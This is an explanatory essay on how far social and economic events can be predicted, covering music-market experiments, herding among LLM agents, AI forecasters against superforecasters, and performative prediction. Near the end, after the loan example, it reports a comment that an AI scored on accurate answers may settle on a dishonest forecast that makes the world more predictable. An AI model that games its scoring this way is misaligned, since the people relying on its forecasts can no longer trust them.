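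Salganik and Watts estimated how much knowing people's tastes in advance would improve forecasts. They used each song's share among people who saw no counts to forecast its share in the worlds of the second experiment. This reduced the total error by only 16% compared with assuming that all 48 songs would do equally well. In a third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older people, the same method reduced the error by 38%. Results from a world in one experiment were almost useless for forecasting a world in the other. They reduced the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the opposite direction.

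The 16% probably understates the value of knowing tastes. Copying spreads the shares further apart, so a good forecaster would predict bigger hits and bigger flops. In a later analysis of the same data, the correlation between shares with and without the counts was 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.56 in the second. A forecaster who stretched the shares by the best fixed amount would have had an R² of about 0.55 in the first experiment and about 0.31 in the second. Most of the variation in the second experiment still came from something other than average taste.

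The experiment by Salganik and colleagues rules out accurate prediction from complete knowledge of the songs and the general public. Their conclusion that such markets have inherent limits on prediction, however much skill or information a forecaster has, goes slightly too far. The worlds differed in who visited them and in what order, so someone who knew that order, and how each visitor would react to any set of counts, could have predicted the outcome in each. To do better with a real song, a forecaster would have to know which few hundred people will hear it first, what mood they will be in and whom they will tell. No intelligence could learn much of that months in advance, when the record company has to choose.

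### Party positions that depend on who answers first

Michael Macy and three co-authors ran a similar experiment on political opinions in 2019. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and reanalyses its data. Americans who had identified as Democrats or Republicans gave their views on 20 statements about social issues. In eight separate worlds of about 230 people each, participants learned before answering which party's supporters had agreed more with the statement so far, but not by how much.

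For 19 of the 20 statements, at least one world ended with greater support from the party that was less likely to agree when nobody could see earlier answers. Commentators in different worlds could have explained why the same position was bound to appeal more to Democrats in one and to Republicans in another.

Not every early lead lasts like this, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues worked out when one can. Suppose people choose in turn between A and B, and when the two are tied, 45% choose A and 55% choose B. The difference between these shares, d, is 0.10. Suppose also that some people follow the majority, so the share choosing A jumps from 35% when A is slightly behind to 55% when it is slightly ahead. The size of this jump, M, is 0.20. If A gets ahead, it will receive 55% of the next choices and can stay ahead for good, even though more people would have preferred B. They prove that this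 can happen whenever M is larger than d. With these numbers, A has at least a 13% chance of a permanent majority.

If M were only 0.06, a slight lead would give A 48% of the next choices, and the lead would tend to disappear. Larger leads could sustain themselves if they were much more persuasive than small ones, but this was rare in practice. In three experiments, including Macy's, the less appealing option won at least one trial in 28 of the 29 cases where M was larger than d, and in only 5 of the 26 where it was not. However, the estimates of M and the outcomes used to check them came largely from the same data, and some trials were so short that the lead might have disappeared if they had continued.

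A forecaster can sometimes know in advance whether a result will be predictable. If one option is much more appealing than the other, it will nearly always win in the end, whatever its early luck. If the two are close and people follow even tiny majorities, the best possible forecast is a probability. Macy's design made reversals more likely because participants saw only which side was ahead, so they could not tell a lead of one percentage point from a lead of forty. On an issue where the parties already disagree sharply, the difference in appeal would be large and a reversal much less likely.

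### Skill, luck and the limit on R²

Martin and colleagues offer a simple way to express the limit. They divide success into skill and luck. Skill covers everything stable about the thing that succeeds, including its quality, its appeal to the audience and the reach of whoever promotes it. Luck is the rest. The highest possible R² is then the share of the variance in success that is due to skill:

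maximum R² = 1 − (average variance of success among things of equal skill ÷ total variance of success)

Suppose half of all films are good and earn $30 million on average, and the other half are bad and earn $10 million on average. The difference between the groups contributes a variance of 100, in millions of dollars squared. If luck adds a variance of 100 within each group, the total is 200, and no forecast made before release and based on quality can have an R² above 0.5.

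Nobody can measure skill directly, so researchers tried to approximate it on Twitter using as much information as they could get. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular websites, and predicted how often other users would repost each one. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

A model using only the tweet's content (the website, the topic and the past success of the same link) had an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the poster, such as follower count, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding how often people had reposted the poster's earlier tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete information. This repost history alone predicted almost as well as all the other information combined.

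Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variance is luck. They also cite an earlier study of Twitter whose predictions matched the average outcome almost perfectly but had an R² of only about 0.34 for individual tweets. Neither result proves that the rest is luck. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is also right on average, but could predict individual days better by looking at the clouds. The models' inputs included each tweet's topic but not whether it was funny, and a current language model might do better.

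The paper's simulation avoids this difficulty because everything about the simulated world was known. It ran 8 billion cascades on a network of 7 million accounts, and each item had a fixed tendency to spread. When every item was equally contagious, a forecaster who knew this and knew who had posted first could reach an R² of at most about 0.93. When contagiousness varied between items by just 15% of its average, the maximum fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each item's exact value. This is probably because more contagious items have larger cascades, whose sizes also vary more.

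Small errors in estimating quality lowered the score further. In another version of the simulation, R² was 0.8 when the forecaster's estimates of contagiousness were typically off by 20%, and below 0.6 when they were off by 30%. A more capable forecaster could therefore score higher by judging quality much better, but not above the limit set by chance in who passes an item on.

That limit also depends on what the forecaster is allowed to know. The simulation used a random draw to decide whether each user would pass an item on. A forecaster with a good model of every user could predict some of those decisions, though the digital twins tested so far would help little because they are poor at telling one person from another. The simulated network is also much simpler than Twitter, so 0.60 illustrates how the limit can fall but is not an estimate of the limit for real posts.

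### Herding among AI agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) repeated Music Lab with language models in place of people. The experiment used 168,480 agents from 13 models and gave each agent an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. Each agent chose four titles from a list of 48 newly written songs, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. As in the original, some agents saw no counts, some saw counts with the songs in random order, and some saw the most recommended songs first.

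All 13 models produced more varied outcomes when agents could see the counts. When the songs were in random order, every model's outcomes were less predictable than those of the human participants. When the most popular songs came first, three of the more capable models produced slightly more predictable outcomes than people did.

The researchers also compared two ways of forecasting a song's popularity in a world. One used the song's appeal to those who saw no counts, which a forecaster could measure in advance. The other used the choices of the first 30 agents or people in that world, so the forecaster had to see part of the outcome first.

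| Who was choosing | Correlation with appeal | Correlation of first 30 with later choices |
|---|---|---|
| People, random order | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| People, most popular first | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5, most popular first | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small model), most popular first | 0.12 | 0.998 |

The population of Gemma agents behaved much like the urn. Appeal scores were almost useless for predicting its downloads, but the first 30 agents' downloads predicted the rest almost perfectly. People relied more on their own judgement than the agents did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the second half of the downloads matched the songs' underlying appeal better than the first half did, a correction that did not appear consistently among the AI agents.

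Differences in design may explain part of the contrast, because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music and had to pick exactly four songs. Hashemi and colleagues also found less herding among the more capable models, and none of the 13 they tested was among the strongest available by then. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using AI agents to forecast human markets, because a simulation with the wrong amount of copying would give the wrong odds even if each agent's private tastes perfectly matched a real person's.

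### Steering without predicting

Someone who reacts to events as they happen, like the propagandist with fifty rumours, does not need to predict them in advance. Martin and colleagues accept that peeking at early results is useful for this, since marketers can adjust their plans in response to initial sales.

In the urn, the number of balls needed to shift the outcome depends on when they are added. Adding one extra red ball before the first draw raises the expected final share of red from 1/2 to 2/3. If the colours are still even after 100 draws, the same increase takes 51 extra red balls. But the early ball leaves a 25% chance that blue will end up with the majority, while the 51 late ones make a red majority almost certain. A manipulator can therefore choose between a small early push and a larger, more reliable late one, and repeated small pushes fall somewhere in between.

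Popularity has a limited influence on people because they can notice that a popular song is bad. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this with 12,207 participants in another version of the music market. They inverted the songs' popularity ranking, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false ranking became true over time as people downloaded the songs that seemed popular, but the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity.

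A large head start can fail to keep an option ahead when people have clear preferences. In one experiment that Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed, people answered seven questions, each a choice between two options, such as two works of art. The researchers gave the less attractive option a false lead of about 110 choices to 10, then let 3,500 people choose. By the end, the less attractive option had lost its majority in all seven questions.

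Small pushes can work in one direction and not the other. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues took more than 100,000 new comments on a website and randomly gave some of them an initial upvote or downvote. Comments that started with an upvote attracted more upvotes than untouched comments did. Those that started with a downvote attracted more votes of both kinds and ended no worse off, apparently because other users came to their defence.

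Seeding therefore works best among options that people like about equally. For example, it can decide which of several decent songs becomes a hit. It is much less useful for getting people to accept something they dislike. A manipulator who could measure M and d would know which leads might last without further help and which would need constant support. Measuring them well would require showing different versions of the same choice to many separate groups, which would be easiest for the owner of a large platform.

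The owner also controls how much people copy one another. In the first Music Lab experiment, visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to whichever song was currently the most popular. Putting that song at the top raised the chance to almost 50%. This favours whichever song gets ahead, so an owner who wants a particular song to win has to falsify the order or promote the song in some other way.

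Showing people false popularity counts may drive them away. After earlier experiments with accurate counts, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking of songs, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Accurate counts can have drawbacks too. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues asked 1,008 people to choose and alter small black-and-white images, and showed half the groups how often others had already chosen each image. With counts shown, success became more unequal, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.61 to 0.69, and people made smaller changes to what they copied. For most of the experiment, independent raters found the images from these groups less creative than those from groups that saw no counts.

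## How far ahead can political and economic events be forecast?

Nobody can rerun an election or a recession the way researchers could restart a music market eight times. To learn how predictable such events are, researchers collect probabilities from many forecasters and score them against what happened.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In October 2022, economists surveyed by *The Wall Street Journal* put the chance of an American recession within a year at 63% on average. There was no recession, so their forecast scored (0.63 − 0)², or 0.40. If there had been one, it would have scored (0.63 − 1)², or 0.14.

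Forecasters do best on this measure by giving their real opinion. If the true chance of a recession was 63%, saying so had an expected score of 0.23, while saying 100% to sound decisive had a worse expected score of 0.37. A single recession that fails to arrive doesn't show that 63% was wrong, because judging accuracy requires an average over many forecasts.

### The human record

From the 1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were little more accurate than giving every outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy declined toward chance as forecasts reached five years ahead.

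Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament in which most questions resolved within a year. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by training volunteers, grouping the best of them, called superforecasters, into teams, and giving their forecasts more weight. By Tetlock's account, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. The tournament was too short to show whether they would have a similar advantage over five or ten years.

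Some political events can be forecast much further ahead than others. In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. On topics where expertise gave no advantage, accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead. A bomb programme takes years and needs large facilities, so it leaves early signs, but the Soviet Union broke into fifteen countries within about three years of the 1988 forecasts.

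Specialist knowledge doesn't always improve forecasts, even over shorter periods. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions asked in 2022 and resolved by mid-2025.

### Economists and recessions

The economists Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. These countries had 153 recessions in that period, and the average private forecast made in April of the year before predicted only five of them. Loungani had earlier found that in about two-thirds of the recessions he studied from the 1990s, forecasters still expected growth for the year as late as April of the recession year. They often misjudged the current state of the economy, partly because official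 growth figures come out months after the period they cover.

But this way of counting makes forecasters look worse than they are. Suppose a country's economy grows by 2% in a normal year and shrinks by 2% in a recession, and the chance of a recession is 35%. The best single forecast is growth of 0.6%, so a forecaster who judges the risk exactly right will "miss" every such recession. The forecast turns negative only when the chance of a recession passes 50%. Recessions occurred in about one in ten of the years studied, and the evidence available 9 to 20 months earlier may seldom justify a probability that high.

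Economists also left useful information unused. In 2009, Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams showed that a simple model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates had been better than professional forecasters at predicting American recessions about a year ahead. Anyone could look up those interest rates, so the professionals could have avoided at least some of their error.

### AI draws level

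The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half the questions are about data series, such as inflation rates or counts of riots, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, after adjusting for question difficulty. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

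AI models have likely caught up with superforecasters sooner than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

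The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. Metaculus compares the probabilities that the teams gave to whatever actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the professionals had led by only 0.26 points per question. The last column below converts each score into the probability the bots would have given the true outcome if the professionals had given it 70%.

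| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one 93.5% of the time, but the result is too noisy to rule out a real lead of several points for either side. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, down from nine in the spring.

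### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Teams usually beat individuals, so these scores understate what superforecasters can do. The company also objects that many "market questions" are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which few of its clients need to know. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison with the 2024 round becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

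The Metaculus contest avoids the first problem. In the spring round, the professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same week, had three days for each question, and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. But the questions resolved within a few months, so the near-parity between bots and professionals is weak evidence about forecasting several years ahead.

Entrants may also copy the market, because ForecastBench shows them the market's price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entrants with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

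That test was slightly harsh because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, but entrants had seen a price from ten days earlier. Dominus also estimated that an entrant who copied the older price would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index, which rescales the Brier score so that perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 scored above 70.9, including the superforecasters at 75.6 and Cassi at 76.6. Some of the other 67 may have been lucky.

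Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave AI agents 287 questions dated 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before then, with market prices hidden. On the 54 questions that also had a price on the prediction market Polymarket, the best three agents scored slightly above the market. Without search, all eight agents scored below it. The leading agents can therefore match a market by reading the news, without seeing its prices.

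Some AI traders have gone further and made money from the markets' mistakes. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another that an AI was beating the stock market by 25%. If every price on Kalshi were fair, no strategy would have more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. With enough traders, somebody might still do it by luck, but skill is the likelier explanation because the first founder's company, Preseen, also entered bots that finished second and fifth in Metaculus's spring bot tournament.

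These profits are compatible with Dominus's result, since a trader can bet only on the few prices that look wrong, whereas a ForecastBench entrant has to answer every question. They show that forecasts can be more accurate than market prices. They are weaker evidence of long-range foresight, because a trader can also profit by reacting to news a few minutes before everyone else.

### A shared limit or a point on a rising line

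AI has drawn level with the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this because they think those humans are already near the limit. Their opponents would expect it too, because a system that improves every year has to pass through the human level at some point, and may happen to be doing so in 2026.

The trend so far slightly favours the opponents. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier score was falling by about 0.016 a year, with no obvious slowdown before AI reached the superforecasters' level. At that rate, the score would fall from 0.081 to zero, or perfect foresight, in about five years. The decline must therefore slow at some point, but nobody knows whether it will do so at 0.08 or at 0.03. At Metaculus, the change from spring to summer was too small to show whether the bots were still gaining.

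The mistakes that AI forecasters make are better evidence that they have not reached the limit of what is knowable. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, argues that they are not close to their ceiling because some of their faults look easy to fix. For example, they can't open some web pages that people can read. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of their eight models without search, but when it could search, it read less than one page per question and so gained little. The models that read the most gained the most, which suggests that Claude Opus 5.5 could improve by reading more.

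Other errors may be harder to remove. On 76 of the 287 questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant answer of 50%, with or without search. Some of these misses are unavoidable, since an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. In other cases the public record was misleading. For example, all the published forecasts of one film's opening weekend were too high, and the agents relied on them. A cleverer reader might have doubted those forecasts, but there may have been no good reason to.

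### When small errors double

Xu and colleagues use the term "predictable time horizon" for the average time over which forecasts stay above a chosen level of accuracy. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by multiplying. If they double every fixed period T, starting from a measurement error e, and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E, then:

horizon = T × log₂(E ÷ e)

Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends the forecast by about 3.3 doubling periods (log₂ 10). If errors double every two days, that is less than a week. Another tenfold improvement adds the same amount.

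Weather forecasts can reach further ahead when they predict averages. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) describes an earlier study in which forecasts of large-scale patterns in the upper air beat the long-run average for about two to three weeks. Forecasts of averages over larger areas and periods of up to 16 days beat it for three to four weeks. Forecasters of society can also extend their range this way, by predicting a decade's average growth instead of next March's.

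Meteorologists can estimate a doubling time by running a good model from slightly different starting points. Nobody has a good enough model of a country to do this, so the formula applies to societies only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable when each event causes more of the same and the forecaster understands how. Bank runs, spreading rumours and the early weeks of an epidemic all fit, at least until the process runs out of depositors, listeners or people to infect. In these cases, an intelligence with far better data would gain only a little more warning.

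Many other social processes work differently. Share prices and exchange rates move mainly because of fresh news, so measuring today's price more precisely doesn't improve the forecast. If the daily shocks are independent, the typical error grows with the square root of time, so it is ten times larger after 100 days than after one. A forecaster who made each day's error ten times smaller could therefore see 100 times further ahead with the same accuracy, whereas the same improvement adds only 3.3 periods when errors double each period. But the forecaster would have to predict 99% of the variance in future shocks.

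Population changes slowly. The people who will be a country's 40-year-olds in 2050 are already teenagers, so a forecast of their number made now can be close, even though migration and deaths will alter it. By contrast, a small mistake about one person's threshold can ruin a forecast at once, as in Granovetter's model of a riot.

A political event usually depends on several factors, some of which can be forecast further ahead than others. The next election's date may be fixed years ahead, and the age of the electorate changes slowly, but a scandal in the last week can decide a close result. Politics and economics therefore have no single forecasting horizon, even before anyone reacts to the forecast. A forecaster could be nearly certain about a country's pension costs in 2045 and have no idea who will govern it in 2032.

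### A test that could separate the two explanations

Researchers could give several generations of AI the same questions and the same archive of evidence, and have them make forecasts at set times before the outcome, such as one week, one month, six months and two years. If newer models kept improving at one week but all scored about the same at two years, however much they read, that would suggest a ceiling at two years. If each new generation did as well at six months as the previous one had done at three, AI forecasting would still be improving. And if errors double at a steady rate, every tenfold cut in short-range error should extend the range of useful forecasts by about the same number of weeks.

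The scores would need a baseline, because an event often becomes easier to predict as it approaches. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) recommends comparing forecasters with the market price at each moment. Few markets trade actively on events years away, so the baseline there might have to be how often similar events have happened. A plateau in the scores would show a limit only for forecasts based on the evidence in the archive. If adding private polls or company records raised the scores, the limit would have come from the public record.

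In the closest existing test, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026, *Is Capability a Liability?*) gave 29 language models the case counts from the first 12 weeks of past American measles seasons, as bare numbers, and asked for a range of likely counts later on. More capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (the correlation between capability and accuracy rankings was 0.64) but less accurate 16 weeks ahead (−0.42). Their 16-week forecasts reflected the early growth but allowed for too much more of it, so the top of the range was usually far too high.

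The pattern also appeared in forecasts of house prices and hyperinflation. When one model forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, its output mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation but rejected that possibility, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high. Weaker models did better with the same numbers, so this failure doesn't mark the limit of what can be predicted. Extra information can also correct it. When the researchers named the country and start date of each series of COVID-19 cases, the more capable models again forecast better than the weaker ones.

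Yes-or-no questions can hide errors in long-range forecasts. In a simulated strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse over long horizons when scored on their whole range of predictions. Tests of how far ahead events can be forecast should therefore score the whole range as well.

The main drawback of testing a model on future events is the wait for results. Researchers can use archives to score forecasts of past events immediately, but only if the model learned nothing about those events in training. If a model's training text runs up to this month, researchers must wait two years to score its two-year forecasts fairly. Developers could shorten the wait by training a modern model only on text written before, say, 2015 and asking it about the decade that followed.

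## What happens when people react to a prediction about them

If a traffic service forecasts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that such reactions ruled out reliable economic forecasts. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued in his 1928 thesis that any forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome.

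The traffic forecast is self-negating, because it becomes false when people learn of it and react. Other forecasts become true because people react to them. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true. He tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict.

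Merton was mainly interested in racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they broke strikes. With few other jobs open to them, many of the excluded workers did break strikes, and the unionists took this as proof. As evidence that exclusion was the cause, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers almost disappeared from industries where unions began to admit them.

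### When a published forecast can still come true

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to the pessimists. They accepted that a public forecast changes the outcome, but asked whether a forecaster could allow for the change and still be right.

Suppose a radio station forecasts the share p of commuters who will take a bridge instead of a tunnel, and the share who then take it is

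f(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p

With no forecast, 60% of drivers would take the bridge, so a forecaster who kept quiet could correctly predict 60%. But if the station broadcasts that figure, some drivers avoid the bridge and only 46% use it. If it broadcasts 46% the next day, 51.6% use it. Each error is 40% as large as the one before, and the forecasts settle at 50%, because broadcasting 50% leads 50% of drivers to use the bridge (0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5).

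A true forecast exists whenever people's reaction to forecasts is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1, so the outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must therefore be equal at some point, called a fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general version of this argument for market prices, and Simon applied it to elections, where a poll may draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the loser (an underdog effect).

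This is a theorem, but it guarantees only that a true forecast exists. To calculate it, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes how many people will believe the forecast. If half the commuters ignored the radio and 60% of that half took the bridge as usual, the true forecast would be about 54% instead of 50%.

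Economists have also questioned how often the theorem applies. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), others think real reactions are seldom continuous.

### A person who always does the opposite

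If a woman is told which of two buttons she will press and always presses the other, no prediction announced to her can be right, however intelligent the predictor is. The theorem does not apply here because her reaction jumps from one button to the other.

But a prediction hidden from her in a sealed envelope could be right every time. The predictor could even announce "left", write "right" in the envelope, and be correct because she does the opposite of what she is told. She can also defy a prediction only where she is free to act otherwise. Few people, for example, would stop eating for a week to refute a forecast that they will eat.

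A group's reaction to a prediction can also change abruptly. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the forecast can decide whether a pupil gets help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes an extreme case in which an event happens if its forecast probability is 50% or less and doesn't happen otherwise. A forecaster who changes each forecast to match the latest result will alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

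Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing the forecast partly at random. In the extreme case, the forecaster could announce either 50% or slightly more, with equal probability. The event would then happen half the time, about as often as forecast. Perdomo also proves that an efficient method can find such forecasts however people react, even if a small change in the forecast abruptly changes their reaction.

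This is a weaker success than it sounds. Anyone who could tell the two announcements apart would notice that the event always followed one and never the other. And a forecast that is always about 50% has an R² of about 0, so it doesn't help predict which events will happen.

### Unpredictability as a strategy

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails and reveal their choices together. The first player wins the round if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player chooses heads with probability q, independently each time, the first player's best possible average win rate is the larger of q and 1 − q. This is 60% when q is 0.6, but only 50% when q is 0.5, even if the first player knows the second's character, history and strategy.

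This is also a theorem, and it holds against any intelligence that cannot foresee the random choice. Tossing a hidden coin protects a player from even a perfect psychologist, but a player who tries to be random in their head is safe only if nobody can model their brain well enough to predict the choice. A player who randomises also gives up the chance to exploit an opponent's habits.

People are bad at randomising without aids. When psychologists ask them to imitate a series of coin tosses, they typically switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time instead of 50%. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a simple machine that looked for such patterns while playing matching pennies. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds (53.3%) against people at the laboratory. With that advantage, the machine would be ahead after 1,000 rounds about 98% of the time, but it would often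 lose a short game.

Professionals with a lot at stake are harder to predict. In a 2003 study of 1,417 football penalties, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that kickers scored about equally often on each side and showed no detectable pattern from one kick to the next. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that leading tennis players also won equally often with serves to either side, though they switched sides slightly more often than they would by chance. A superior predictor could therefore exploit most people a little in contests like these, but it would gain almost nothing against someone who is well practiced or who chooses by flipping a coin.

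### Policies and markets

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in past data may disappear when a government tries to use it. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a percentage point for every point that inflation exceeds it. If people expect 2% inflation and actual inflation varies around that figure, the data will show lower unemployment in years of higher inflation. A government that raises inflation to 6% will get unemployment of 3% at first. Once people expect 6%, unemployment will return to 5%, but inflation will still be 6%.

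The Lucas critique is a warning, backed by economic models and the experience of the 1970s, that a pattern may break when a government relies on it. It does not prove that every such pattern will break. Prediction is still possible, since anyone who knew how people form their expectations could have predicted the return to 5%. That knowledge is hard to get from data collected under a single policy, much as someone watching only the first room learns nothing about the switch in the second.

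Profitable forecasts tend to stop working once people act on them. If traders learned that a share worth $100 today would be worth $110 tomorrow, they would bid it up to nearly $110 today. Paul Samuelson proved in 1965 that if prices already reflect the best possible forecast from some body of information, nobody can use that information to predict how they will change. Whether real prices do reflect it has to be tested. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) examined 97 published methods for predicting share returns and found that the average return was 58% lower after publication than in the original data. It was already 26% lower after the original data ended but before publication, partly because some of the original patterns were luck. So publication seems to remove much of the profit but not all of it.

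A theory can also make a market behave more as the theory predicts. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo on the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. Traders used the formula to decide what to pay, which moved real prices closer to the formula's.

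The investor George Soros uses "reflexivity" more broadly, for a loop in which people's beliefs affect events and the events then affect their beliefs. For example, rising house prices make lenders more confident, and their loans push prices up further until the boom collapses. This is a way of interpreting history, supported by selected cases, and it cannot be used to predict when a boom will end. Soros's profits suggest that someone who keeps a forecast private can still partly predict a reflexive market. But trading on a private forecast can reveal it, because other traders notice large purchases.

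### Training a model on people who react to it

Researchers have recently turned these older ideas into a branch of machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower more interest, and so makes default more likely. The paper calls a model "performatively stable" if it still fits the data best after people have reacted to its predictions. Retraining a stable model on the new data would produce the same model, so it is like the 50% forecast for the bridge.

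Stable forecasts do not always have the smallest error. The following loan example, adapted from the 2020 paper with numbers added, shows this. Half the applicants are strong and have a 70% chance of repaying at the average interest rate. A higher forecast gets them a lower rate, and every ten points by which the forecast exceeds 50% raise their chance of repaying by two points. The other half are weak and have a 30% chance at the average rate. A lower forecast gets them a higher rate, and every ten points by which it falls below 50% lower their chance by two points.

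| Forecast for strong applicants | Share who then repay | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, which fits the old data | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75%, the stable forecast | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83%, the forecast with the smallest error | 77% | 0.183 |

The forecast of 83% is false, but it scores better than the true one. The bank's exaggeration makes strong applicants safer and weak ones riskier, so both groups become easier to predict. A comment on the essay *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes the same incentive for an AI whose only task is to answer questions accurately. The AI gains points both by being accurate and by making the world more predictable, so it may settle on a dishonest answer.

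In the loan example, retraining moves the figure from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and soon to 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always reaches a stable model if the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved and people's reactions are weak enough. In simple cases like the bridge, "weak enough" means that changing the forecast by one point changes the outcome by less than one point.

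*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that just beyond that threshold, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game between several players, for which nobody knows a fast method. If none exists, this would limit a superior intelligence as well. But the result concerns the worst cases, with many adjustable numbers in the model. Simple trial and error works for a single forecast, such as the share of drivers on a bridge.

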